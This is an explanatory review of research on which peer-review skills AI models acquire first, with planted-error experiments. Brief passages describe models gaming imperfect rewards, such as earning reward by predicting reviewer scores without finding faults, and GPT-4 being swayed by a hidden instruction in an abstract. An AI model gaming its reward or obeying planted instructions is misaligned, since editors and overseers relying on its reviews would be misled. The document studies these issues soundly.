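# Which research-review skills AI systems acquire first

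## What a reviewer checks and how skill at each check is measured

In peer review, researchers examine a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. They look for mistakes, judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and advise the editors on whether to accept the paper. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to read whole manuscripts and write credible reviews around 2023, according to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026). AI systems have also begun to do research themselves. If they take over much of the work in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, they may write more papers than people can read. People would then have to rely on AI reviewers, and it would matter a good deal which parts of reviewing those systems had learned.

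Reviewing takes several skills, and conferences already ask about some of them separately. ICML (2026), a large machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to assess soundness, presentation, significance and originality. NeurIPS (2026) uses nearly the same four headings, with "quality" for soundness and "clarity" for presentation. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, asks for ratings of soundness, significance and novelty. Soundness alone covers tasks with little in common, such as looking up a reference and following a proof. A finer division that leaves out presentation gives seven skills: checking citations, checking numbers, checking code, checking proofs, finding flaws in method, judging novelty and judging significance.

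### Seven checks on one paper

Suppose a team submits a paper on text classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories. Some of the examples in the training data carry the wrong label, and the team proposes a rule for deleting suspect examples before training. They claim that the rule raises accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average over four datasets. They also prove a theorem about it, release their code, and describe the rule as the first of its kind. (The paper is invented, and so are its faults.)

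The reviewer might start with the **citations**. In the introduction, the team writes that an earlier study showed wrong labels harm small models most. She checks that the study exists by looking up its title, authors, venue and year in a database. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test set of bibliography entries for citation checkers, classifies the ways an entry can fail, such as an invented identifier, real authors attached to a made-up title, or a title one or two words away from a real one. This entry is fine, but the lookup can't show whether the study supports the team's claim. To check that, she reads the study and finds that it used models of only one size, so it cannot support the sentence that cites it.

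The reviewer next checks the **numbers**. Without the rule, the team's classifier scores 81.0, 76.4, 88.2 and 70.4 percent on the four datasets; with it, the scores are 83.1, 78.0, 88.9 and 72.8. The averages are 79.0 and 80.7, a gain of 1.7 points, but the team claims 2.7. A reviewer can find this error with no outside source and almost no knowledge of the field. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) divides such work into eleven kinds of check, including row and column totals, percentages that should sum to one hundred, agreement between abstract and body, and constants that recur through a paper.

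For the **code**, the reviewer compares the team's description with the script they released. According to the paper, the team used validation data, which researchers set aside for tuning, to choose the cut-off for deleting an example. The released script uses the test data instead, which inflates the final score. She could not find this out from the PDF alone. She can also run the script, though a run that finishes may still fail to test the claim. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks papers claim by claim, accepts a run as evidence only when its dataset, split, metric and model all match those in the claim.

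The theorem gives an upper bound on the share of correctly labelled examples that the rule deletes. To check the **proof**, the reviewer follows the derivation line by line and finds a step that holds only if labelling mistakes are unrelated to message length, an assumption the team never states. A derivation can also be consistent but start from a wrong equation, as Zubeldia and colleagues note, so she also has to compare the starting point with the standard form. If the team had written the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program could have checked every step, but someone would still need to confirm that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim.

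**Method** concerns whether the experiment supports the conclusion. The team tuned the training settings for the classifier that used their rule but left the other on its defaults, so the gain may come from the settings. They also didn't try deleting the same number of examples at random, which would have shown whether it matters which ones are deleted. Every figure in a paper can be correct and the conclusion still not follow, so ICML tells reviewers to check whether the experiments test the hypotheses. This is difficult partly because the reviewer has to think of experiments the paper doesn't mention, such as random deletion.

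To judge **novelty**, she searches beyond the team's own bibliography and finds that a speech-recognition group published the same rule four years earlier under another name. The work could still count as original, because ICML accepts new combinations of existing ideas, so she must decide whether moving the rule from speech to text adds enough insight. **Significance** is harder to judge and partly requires her to predict what other researchers will do. Reviewers are asked to consider whether others will build on the work and whether even a modest improvement could open new directions. They should judge this separately from soundness, since a correct paper can be a minor one.

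These skills overlap slightly. For example, choosing a cut-off on test data is a flaw in method, but the reviewer could find it only by reading code. Researchers also define the categories differently. The "general issues" in the test that Zubeldia and colleagues built range from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper, so a score on them does not measure skill at checking method as defined above.

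### Detection rate, precision and false-positive rate

Three quantities describe how well a checker finds errors.

- The **detection rate**, which statisticians call recall, is the share of the errors present that the checker finds.
- **Precision** is the share of the checker's flags that point to real errors.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of sound statements that the checker wrongly flags.

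A checker can find most errors and wrongly flag only a small share of sound statements, yet still be a nuisance to use because most of its flags are false. Suppose a set of papers contains 5,000 checkable statements, of which 50 are wrong. If the checker finds 80% of the wrong statements, it raises 40 correct flags. If it also flags 5% of the 4,950 sound ones, it raises about 248 false flags. Its precision is then 40 out of about 288, or about 14%, so an editor who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong about six times out of seven.

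The cause is the rarity of errors. If *p* is the share of statements that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When only 1% of statements are wrong (*p*), the false-alarm rate *f* applies to 99 times as many statements as the detection rate *d*. Cutting *f* from 5% to 1% raises precision to about 45%, while raising *d* from 80% to 100% brings it only to about 17%. An editor dealing with too many false alarms therefore gains more from a checker that flags fewer sound statements than from one that finds the last few errors.

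Precision measured on a test set can mislead for the same reason. Test builders include many errors because a test with few would need to be very large. In two divisions of the HALLMARK set, 54% and 62.5% of the entries are faulty. At 54%, the checker in the example would have a precision of about 95% with the same detection and false-positive rates. Kim and colleagues base their main comparison on those two rates, which don't depend on how common errors are.

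The term "false-positive rate" has two meanings in these studies. Kim and colleagues use it as defined above, for the share of valid entries wrongly flagged. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of flags that are clearly false, measured on copies of papers in which they planted nothing. The checker in the worked example has a false-positive rate of 5% by the first definition and about 86% by the second. The first definition suits bibliographies because anyone can count the valid entries. Nobody knows how many sound statements a twelve-page paper contains, so for a free-form review the flags may be the only thing to count. The share of false flags is not exactly one minus precision, because Zubeldia and colleagues also label some flags "ambiguous", and these count toward the total but not as false.

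### Two standards for arrival

AI systems have acquired a review skill when they perform it to a stated standard. That standard can be matching human reviewers, or it can be a fixed level of reliability, such as catching 80% of errors with no more than one in ten flags being false. The limit on false flags is necessary because a checker that flagged every sentence would catch every error.

The two standards can rank the same skills in opposite orders. The following figures are made-up detection rates for three successive AI models, all of which keep their false flags within the limit.

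| | Human reviewers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in proofs | 25% | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Flaws in method | 90% | 55% | 82% | 92% |

The same models acquire these skills in a different order depending on the standard used. Model A meets the human standard for proof checking, but no model meets it for method until Model C. Proof checking comes first by this standard because the humans in the table are bad at it. If the standard is fixed at 80%, Model B is the first to meet it for method, and proof checking comes last.

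Real reviewers may be weak at some of these skills, if only because they lack the time. NeurIPS does not expect reviewers of theory papers to verify every line. ICML reviewers rate their confidence on a five-point scale, and the three lowest ratings all include a statement that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. Matching such a reviewer on proofs therefore doesn't show that an AI system can check them well, because the reviewer may not have read them.

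Which standard to use depends on the purpose. An editor deciding whether an AI system could stand in for a human reviewer wants to know how it compares with humans. Someone who plans to rely on the system without anyone checking its work needs it to meet a fixed level of skill, even if human reviewers fall short of that level. A fixed level is hard to define for novelty and significance because there is seldom an agreed right answer.

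### One pass, instructions and tools

A score depends on both the model and the conditions it works under. In the simplest setup, the model receives the paper and a short request, then writes its review in one pass without being able to open cited studies or run scripts. It can check a citation only against the paper itself and what it learned in training, so a poor score may be due more to limited access than to a lack of skill.

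Zubeldia and colleagues tested these conditions separately. They asked each of three models for a referee report, first in one sentence and then, in a separate run, with 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. They also ran one of the models with the short request and again with long instructions inside Claude Code, which lets a model read files, run Python and fetch papers. Finally, they built a scaffold, software around the models that divides the work and forces particular checks. To check citations, the scaffold first selects up to ten important statements, then downloads the papers they cite and has a model judge each statement with the cited paper attached. To check numbers, models from two companies extract them independently, and ordinary code does the arithmetic on those the models agree on.

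Comparing the short request with the long instructions isolates the effect of instructions, and comparing the single pass with Claude Code isolates the effect of tools and repeated steps. The comparison with the scaffold isolates a single cause less well, because the scaffold combines models from three companies and makes more calls to them. Results also depend on time and token limits, which Yue and colleagues set at 60 minutes and ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) per paper for every system. Models may acquire skills in a different order with tools than in a single pass, because tools help most with checks that require a lookup or a calculation.

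### Three kinds of answer key

To score a reviewer, researchers need an answer key, a record of the correct judgments.

**Planted errors** are errors that experimenters insert into a paper, so they know where each one is and can compute a detection rate directly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. He points out that the method cannot measure precision, because the original papers contain uncatalogued faults, and that planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make. Scores for different skills are also hard to compare. Zubeldia and colleagues grade errors as subtle, clear or blatant only within each type, so a model may score higher on numbers than on proofs merely because the planted numerical errors were easier.

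**Natural errors** are mistakes that a paper's authors made themselves and that became known through a correction, retraction, withdrawal or later check. They are realistic by definition, but they include only errors that somebody eventually caught. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) counts a hit when an AI system's complaint matches the flawed paper's authors' description of the error. A complaint that matches nothing may be false, or it may be a second error that those authors never noticed, so precision is again only a rough estimate.

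**Human ratings** can measure any skill, and they are almost the only measure researchers have for novelty and significance. Wu and colleagues observe that they capture qualities such as insight and practical use. But they take a lot of expert time, and the experts disagree. Litvak thinks human reviews vary too much in quality to be a satisfying standard. If two experts disagree about whether a result is new, an AI system that agrees with one of them is not clearly right or wrong.

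## Reasons to expect one order of arrival rather than another

There are four arguments for expecting AI systems to acquire some of these skills before others. They are based on how developers train models, how far a reviewer has to look to find an error, which texts models learn from, and how closely a model's abilities improve together. Most of the research behind them is about AI tasks in general, so applying it to peer review takes some extrapolation.

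### Skills that a program can check

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. In the older method, a second model trained to predict human preferences gives the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives the score by comparing the model's final answer with a reference or running the model's code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the term RLVR to the training recipe for a model called Tülu 3.

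Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make this training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and the score separates better solutions from worse ones. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

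Arithmetic, formal proofs and code with thorough tests meet nearly all of these conditions. No program can determine whether an experiment tests its hypothesis. Significance meets almost none of the conditions, since experts disagree about it and the evidence takes years to come in. The predicted order is therefore numbers, code and formal proofs first, then method, with novelty and significance last. Proofs in ordinary prose fall somewhere in between. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key, but it will pass a faulty derivation that happens to end in the right number, and a referee has to check the derivation.

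The argument also assumes that learning to solve problems makes a model better at finding faults in other people's solutions, since RLVR mostly rewards solving. This skill transfers more easily for numbers, because the model can redo the calculation, than for code. Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Developers could train models to find faults directly by planting errors in papers and rewarding a model for locating them. A program could then also check whether the model had found some kinds of flaws in method.

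Two recent experiments suggest that the line between checkable and uncheckable skills is less firm than the predicted order implies. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find reasons why a paper's main claims might not hold, a task that includes much of reviewing its method. Other language models supplied the reward. Two judged whether each criticism was correct and whether it threatened a main claim, and a matcher checked for overlap with good criticisms already on record. Training raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, from 11.2 to 45.1 out of 100. Claude Opus 5, a leading commercial model, scored 39.1. Opus 5 found more of the known problems (73.8% against 51.4%), but more of its criticisms were wrong or minor. A language model also graded the final test, but on seven papers the automatic labels agreed with experts about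 as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

The other experiment concerns significance. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same field and year and rewarded a model for picking the one with more citations, which a program can check. Their larger model improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on test pairs, about level with GPT-5.4 at 81.6%, and scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period. But it was given only titles and abstracts. Without the evidence, a model can predict which papers will attract attention, but it can't distinguish an important result from one that would be important if it were true. The experiment contradicts the prediction that significance comes last if one accepts citation counts as the standard, but not otherwise.

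Both experiments rely on an imperfect check, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which has a judge model score answers against written criteria, argues that training is robust to errors in the reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that, in experiments on arithmetic, systematic errors can slow training, stop it short of its best result or ruin it. *Checking the Checkers* finds that most such conflicts disappear once one distinguishes the types of error. In reviewing, systematic errors seem the more likely type. For example, a judge that accepted every complaint about missing baselines would train a model to make that complaint even when it was unwarranted.

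The checkability argument would be much weaker if RLVR improved uncheckable skills as much as checkable ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a result that hints at this. Training a small model only on mathematics problems with verifiable answers raised its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 26.5 to 64.2, and its score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.8. I would give this result little weight because the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have gained simply by learning to give usable answers.

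### Whether checking is easier than producing

Ryu and colleagues could use models as judges because judging a criticism is easier than thinking of one. Many people who hope to oversee AI with AI rely on the more general claim that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large codebase. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can judge much more easily whether it is real.

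The claim is strongest for problems with short certificates, pieces of evidence that settle the answer quickly. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the two factors in a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class that a computer can solve within such a bound. Most researchers believe P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can also produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing each, so the difference between checking and solving lies in how much work the search takes.

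Language models also show a gap between checking an answer and producing one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes models that learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, but did not learn to generate them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, in which recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it.

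But NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it is no evidence that checking is easy elsewhere. A reviewer can often show that a paper contains an error by pointing to it, but there is usually no short proof that a paper contains no errors. Leike's example therefore supports the hope that people can weed out an AI reviewer's false flags, which would raise precision. It gives much less reason to hope that they can raise the detection rate, because checking the flags doesn't reveal errors that no one flagged.

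This reason is harder to apply to a long argument with one hidden false premise. To find the unstated assumption in the invented paper's proof, a reviewer has to check what every step assumes. Suppose the proof has 200 steps and a checker wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently. It would then clear a sound proof only about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). A more lenient checker would clear sound proofs more often but might miss the hidden premise. A formal proof avoids the problem because its author supplies the certificate.

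Finding the errors in a paper is more like producing an answer than checking one, because a complete review is a list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that models judge a given item more reliably than they list every acceptable one. It also discusses a contrary result from software testing, where models were better at writing test oracles (statements of what a program should do) than at telling which oracles were correct. An older study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), measured three abilities separately: writing an answer, telling good answers from bad, and writing a critique. Peer review needs the last of these, because a verdict of "unsound" that doesn't identify the fault gives an editor nothing to check.

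Where people share no standard for the answer, it is unclear even what checking it would mean. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes the checker in such domains as an approximate judgment of quality, so choosing outputs with it raises their expected quality but does not guarantee a correct one. Sometimes checking an answer is harder than producing it. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. A claim that a paper will change its field is similarly easy to make and slow to test. The dispute over delegating alignment research to AI is partly about how much of that research is harder to check than to produce.

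### How far a reviewer has to look

According to the locality argument, an error is harder for a model to find when finding it requires more reading. A model can compare two numbers in one table more easily than two statements ten pages apart, and it cannot compare a sentence with a paper it has never seen. If so, AI systems should first learn to find errors visible in one passage, then errors that require reading the whole paper, then errors that require other papers or knowledge that a field seldom writes down.

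In the invented paper, a reviewer can see the wrong average in a single table. She has to connect two distant passages to notice that the abstract repeats the wrong gain, and open another paper to catch the unsupported citation. Noticing the missing comparison with random deletion takes a sense of which rival explanations an experiment like this has to rule out, and researchers mostly pick up that sense from practice.

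On this view, AI systems would acquire parts of most of the seven skills early and other parts late. For example, an unsuitable statistical test and a missing control are both flaws in method, but the test may be visible in a single sentence, while no sentence shows that a control is missing. It would therefore be a mistake to ask when AI systems will acquire "method" as a whole. Novelty is the one skill that would not split this way, since almost all of it depends on other papers.

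Every system missed the same seven of the 100 errors Litvak planted, and all seven were omissions, where he had deleted information. Seven is a small number, and a reader who knows what such papers normally report could notice some of the gaps without opening another source. But the reader would have to bring that knowledge, because it isn't in the text.

Refuting the argument would require comparing errors of similar difficulty at different distances from the evidence that exposes them. If models without a search tool caught contradictions between papers as often as contradictions within a paragraph, distance would not be the obstacle. The argument would also be weakened if models did no better when given the cited papers, because lack of access could not then explain the earlier failures.

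### What models learn from reading reviews

Models are also trained on many reviews, and a model trained to imitate text can learn the phrasing of a judgment without the ability to make that judgment. This is especially likely with novelty, because "The contribution is incremental" is a common sentence in reviews, fits most papers tolerably well, and can be written without searching the literature. The training-text argument therefore implies that models will comment fluently on novelty before they can judge it accurately. A study based on how good a review sounds to people would date the skill earlier than one based on checking whether earlier work really anticipates the paper.

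Decent evidence supports the general mechanism. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example reviews, mainly teaches style and structure. Zubeldia and colleagues tested OpenReviewer-8B, a model fine-tuned on about 79,000 reviews from two machine-learning conferences. It found 1.7% of the errors they planted in papers from the same field, though the model's small size may partly explain the failure.

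Ryu and colleagues control for size by following one small model through its training. On a test drawn from reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals, the model began with an F1 score of 22.7. Imitating good criticisms of conference papers raised the score to 26.8, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 58.7. So most of the improvement came from rewards for correct and relevant criticism, even though the examples for imitation had passed a quality filter. Unfiltered material is worse, since the grading model labelled 45% of the 23,215 review points in their dataset as not sound. People wrote about three-fifths of the points in the whole dataset.

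Whether reinforcement learning helps depends on what the reward measures. *ReviewRL* (2025) gives a model part of its reward for matching the average score from human reviewers. A model can earn that part by guessing what reviewers will think of a paper, without finding anything wrong with it.

None of these studies isolates novelty, which Ryu and colleagues deliberately left out, so the prediction about novelty remains an extrapolation. Researchers could test it by taking AI reviews that call a paper unoriginal, looking up the earlier work they name, and asking experts whether that work contains the idea. If successive models improved on this measure as early as they learned to write convincing paragraphs about novelty, the argument would be wrong.

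### One general ability

The remaining argument is that there is little order to explain. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so perhaps a single ability drives all the review skills. In that case, each skill seems to arrive when that ability is strong enough to pass whatever test researchers happened to use for it.

A simple model shows how this works. Let *C* be a system's capability and *D* the difficulty of a test, and suppose that

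detection rate = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A system detects 80% of errors when its capability *C* exceeds their difficulty *D* by about 1.4. If researchers plant subtle numerical errors (*D* = 3) and blatant errors in proofs (*D* = 1), proof checking arrives first. If they plant blatant numerical errors and subtle errors in proofs, the order reverses for the same AI systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also describes each model by one capability number. It reports that this number predicts benchmark scores well, with exceptions where models specialise.

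The correlations behind this argument are strong. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the median was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed twelve benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Some of this arises because newer models are better at most things, and release date explained about half the variation in the leading factor. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a withheld benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best.

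Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for why the skills rise together, which correlation alone cannot tell apart. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs everything. In the "contingent" one, developers pay to improve many unrelated abilities at once. A second, smaller pattern in the scores weakly supports the contingent explanation. Anthropic's Claude models did well at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, and less well at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because the company had concentrated on agentic coding. If the contingent explanation is right, review skills will arrive in the order developers choose to train them, and checkable skills will often cost less to train.

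If one system repeatedly beat another at checking proofs but lost to it at judging methods on the same papers, that would count against a single ability, because no single score per system could account for both results. Training that raised one review skill and left the rest unchanged would also count against it. Ryu and colleagues, however, found that training on conference papers carried over somewhat to other material. The model's F1 score rose from 7.2 to 10.5 on code review and from 13.8 to 20.1 on legal contracts, though both scores remained low.

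### Where the predictions part

The arguments mostly agree that AI systems should learn to check simple arithmetic early and to judge significance late, so finding that pattern would do little to show which argument is right. Their predictions differ more for the skills in the table below. The table has no column for the general-capability argument because it makes the same prediction for every skill, which is that the result will depend on the difficulty of the test.

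| Skill | Checkability | Locality | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Early for whether a source exists, later for whether it supports the claim | Late unless the model can open the source | Earlier in fields the model has read widely |
| Proofs in ordinary prose | After formal proofs | Early for one bad step, late for a missing assumption | No clear prediction |
| Method | Late, unless models can supply the reward | Early for stated faults, late for missing controls | Fluent criticism before accurate criticism |
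| Significance | Last, unless citation counts are the standard | Late | Fluent opinion before good judgment |

The arguments lead to the most different predictions for citation checking. It looks like clerical work that one would give an assistant before trusting them with a proof, so one might expect AI systems to learn it early. A program can settle part of it with a database lookup, and if checkability alone determined the order, AI systems should learn that part at about the same time as arithmetic. But the evidence lies outside the paper, and a model without access to it has to rely on memory, which suggests a later arrival.

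Models can catch more citation errors from memory in some fields than in others. Zubeldia and colleagues judged that general knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors they planted in machine-learning papers, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong source, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. Forcing a system to read the cited papers gave it a clear lead in astrophysics but none in machine learning. A score for citation checking therefore depends heavily on the field and on whether the system opened the sources. To find out whether a model lacks the skill or only the source, an experimenter has to test it on the same errors with and without the cited papers.

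## Experiments that plant several kinds of error in the same papers

Review skills are hard to compare across separate studies because the papers, the models and the rules for counting a success differ. A few experiments avoid most of this problem by planting several kinds of error in the same papers and giving every AI system the same copies. One kind of error can still be harder to find than another, which limits what readers can infer from the scores about which skills AI systems acquire first.

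### Three tasks for GPT-4 in 2023

For the first of three reviewing tasks in *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer-science papers, each with one deliberate mathematical or conceptual error. They gave GPT-4 each paper with three different prompts, ran each prompt three times, and counted an error as found if any of the nine responses identified it. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors. Eight other models, including Google's Bard, found none.

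All six papers in which GPT-4 missed the error lacked a complete proof of the false claim. Finding the error therefore required outside knowledge, not just checking the reasoning for a bad step. For example, a sample paper in one of the prompts claims that any method of searching a sorted list of *m* numbers needs at least √*m* comparisons in the worst case. Nothing in the paper contradicts this, but a reader who knows binary search, which halves the list at every step, knows that about log *m* comparisons are enough. The six failures fit the locality argument, though they cover only four topics, because two appeared in both an easier and a harder version.

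The second task was to verify the checklists that NeurIPS authors fill in about their own papers. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' labels in 86.6% of 119 cases. But Liu and Shah chose only items that the authors answered "yes", and 86.6% of those answers were correct, so a reviewer who believed every author would have scored the same. GPT-4 was more useful than such a reviewer because it disputed 75% of the false answers. If every answer was a plain yes or no, it caught about 12 of 16 false answers and wrongly objected to about 12 true ones.

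For the third task, Liu and Shah wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one was clearly better, for example because it reported an additional result. GPT-4 chose the wrong abstract in six pairs, which is no better than chance. Bombastic language swayed it in one pair, and a hidden instruction in another.

The three scores have different baselines, so the apparent order of checklists first, then errors, then overall quality may not be the order in which AI systems acquire these skills. A reviewer who does no work gets 86.6% on the checklists, 50% on the pairs and 0% on the errors. The pairs also tested more than a sense of quality, since GPT-4 failed one by misreading a lower bound and another by misreading the range of a parameter.

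### Four kinds of error in thirty preprints

Zubeldia and colleagues designed a much larger comparison, using 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, none longer than 20 pages. All appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the originals.

Each paper has one clean copy and three faulty copies. Each faulty copy contains four errors, one each in a citation, a number and the mathematics, plus one "general issue". Across the three copies, each type appears once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. The total is 357 errors rather than 360 because one astrophysics paper had too few equations. A language model proposed the edits, and a program rejected any that stopped the paper from compiling or changed which source a sentence cited. The citation errors are therefore all misreports of real sources, and the test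 does not cover fabricated references, which a database lookup can expose. The table gives some of the astrophysics errors.

| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A rate taken from a cited paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | A cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | The abstract ends a range at 0.35, the body at 0.34 | About 40% of cases are inadmissible and "the remaining 75%" acceptable |
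| Mathematics | A minor term in an equation changes sign | An equation adds quantities with different units |
| General issues | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The abstract contradicts the body on how fast computing costs grow |

There were twelve reviewers. Six were single models, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each counted twice, once with the one-sentence request and once with the 978 lines of instructions. Two more were Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available reviewing tools, one of which, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, read only the astrophysics papers. The last was Skepthical, the scaffold that Zubeldia and colleagues built. Besides checking numbers and cited papers, Skepthical extracts a paper's main equations, tests them with computer-algebra software, and compares any equation that the paper merely asserts with its standard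 form. It also uses models from three companies to read the whole paper for general faults.

Three other models, one from each of the same companies, judged by majority vote whether a review had found each planted error. When the judges were split or unsure, one of them looked again with the full paper attached. All three agreed in 93.5% of cases. They showed no tendency to favour reviews by a model from their own company.

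One of the researchers also judged all the reviews of a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel decided that a review had found the error and the researcher decided that it had not, which suggests that the published detection rates are slightly too high. The detection rate on that paper was 34.8% by the panel's verdicts and 31.1% by the researcher's.

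### Detection by type and field

The table gives the percentage of planted errors that the main systems found. In each cell, the first figure is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning.

| Reviewer | Numbers | Mathematics | Citations | General issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short request | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 22 / 29 | 67 / 69 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 18 / 58 | 73 / 84 |
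| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 9 / 13 | 49 / 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 21 / 58 | 58 / 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 4 / 0 | 27 / 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 11 / 27 | 36 / 58 |
| Claude Code, short request | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 9 / 16 | 44 / 56 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 27 / 60 | 56 / 76 |
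| Skepthical | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 47 / 53 | 82 / 84 |

The models found citation errors least often in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was Gemini with the short request in astrophysics, which found two citation errors and one mathematical error. In 16 of the 18, the models found numerical errors at least as often as mathematical ones, but the difference was often only a few points. Each percentage is based on about 45 errors, and most of the 95% confidence intervals extend 8 to 18 points either way.

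The weakest reviewers catch general issues first, partly because the category includes spelling mistakes. In machine learning, the systems that worked at all found an average of 71% of the "subtle" general issues, which were typos and similar slips, but only 45% of the "clear" ones, such as a results section that contradicts the methods. A weak reviewer's score for general issues therefore measures proofreading as much as understanding of the paper.

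With the short request, GPT-5.5 beat Claude and Claude beat Gemini on every type of error in both fields. One would expect this ranking if a single general ability drove all four skills. But the gaps were large. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all the astrophysics errors and Gemini found 11.9%, and most of that difference came from errors in mathematics and numbers.

### What instructions, code and cited papers changed

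The long instructions helped the weaker models most. Gemini's total rose from 12% to 37% in astrophysics and from 11% to 51% in machine learning. Claude's rose from 37% to 53% in astrophysics and from 44% to 72% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 gained 17 points in machine learning but almost nothing in astrophysics.

Much of this gain came from telling the model what kinds of error to look for. Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a third prompt of 471 words that named the four types and gave a brief example of each. It raised the single models' totals by 8 to 16 points in astrophysics and 12 to 38 points in machine learning. The long prompt added little more for those models on average.

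The medium prompt also changed the order of the skills. With the long instructions, the models found at least as large a share of the numerical errors as of the mathematical ones in five of the six comparisons (three models in two fields). With the medium prompt, they found a larger share of the mathematical errors in four of the six. For example, GPT-5.5 found 91% of the mathematical errors and 89% of the numerical ones in astrophysics, and Gemini found 80% and 64% in machine learning. This suggests that the order partly reflects where the prompt directed the models' effort.

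Access to tools helped only when the instructions told the model to use them. Given only the short request, Claude Code read the paper and replied without running any code, and it found fewer errors than Claude did in a single pass. Given the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers, and its detection rate was 12 points higher on numbers and 16 points higher on mathematics than Claude's in a single pass with the same instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues call both gains significant, meaning that the difference changed sign in fewer than 5% of resamples of the papers. Claude Code showed no significant gain on the machine learning papers, which contained fewer equations (a median of 5, against 12 in astrophysics).

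Skepthical has to download the cited papers. Claude Code could also have downloaded them, but it never did in the astrophysics runs. Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53%, while Claude Code and two of the single models found 58% to 60%. The two single models opened no cited papers by design, and Claude Code is not known to have opened any in the machine learning runs.

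Part of the explanation is that general knowledge of the field could expose more of the machine-learning errors. The three single models with long instructions found 17% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that the models would still have found about 40% in machine learning if the errors there had had the same mix as in astrophysics. The mix therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gain, and the researchers attribute the rest to the models' greater familiarity with machine-learning papers. The estimate is rough because a language model sorted the errors in one pass. Different models also planted the errors in the two fields, so the machine-learning ones may have been easier in other ways. But easier errors should also have raised Skepthical's score substantially, and it rose by only about seven points.

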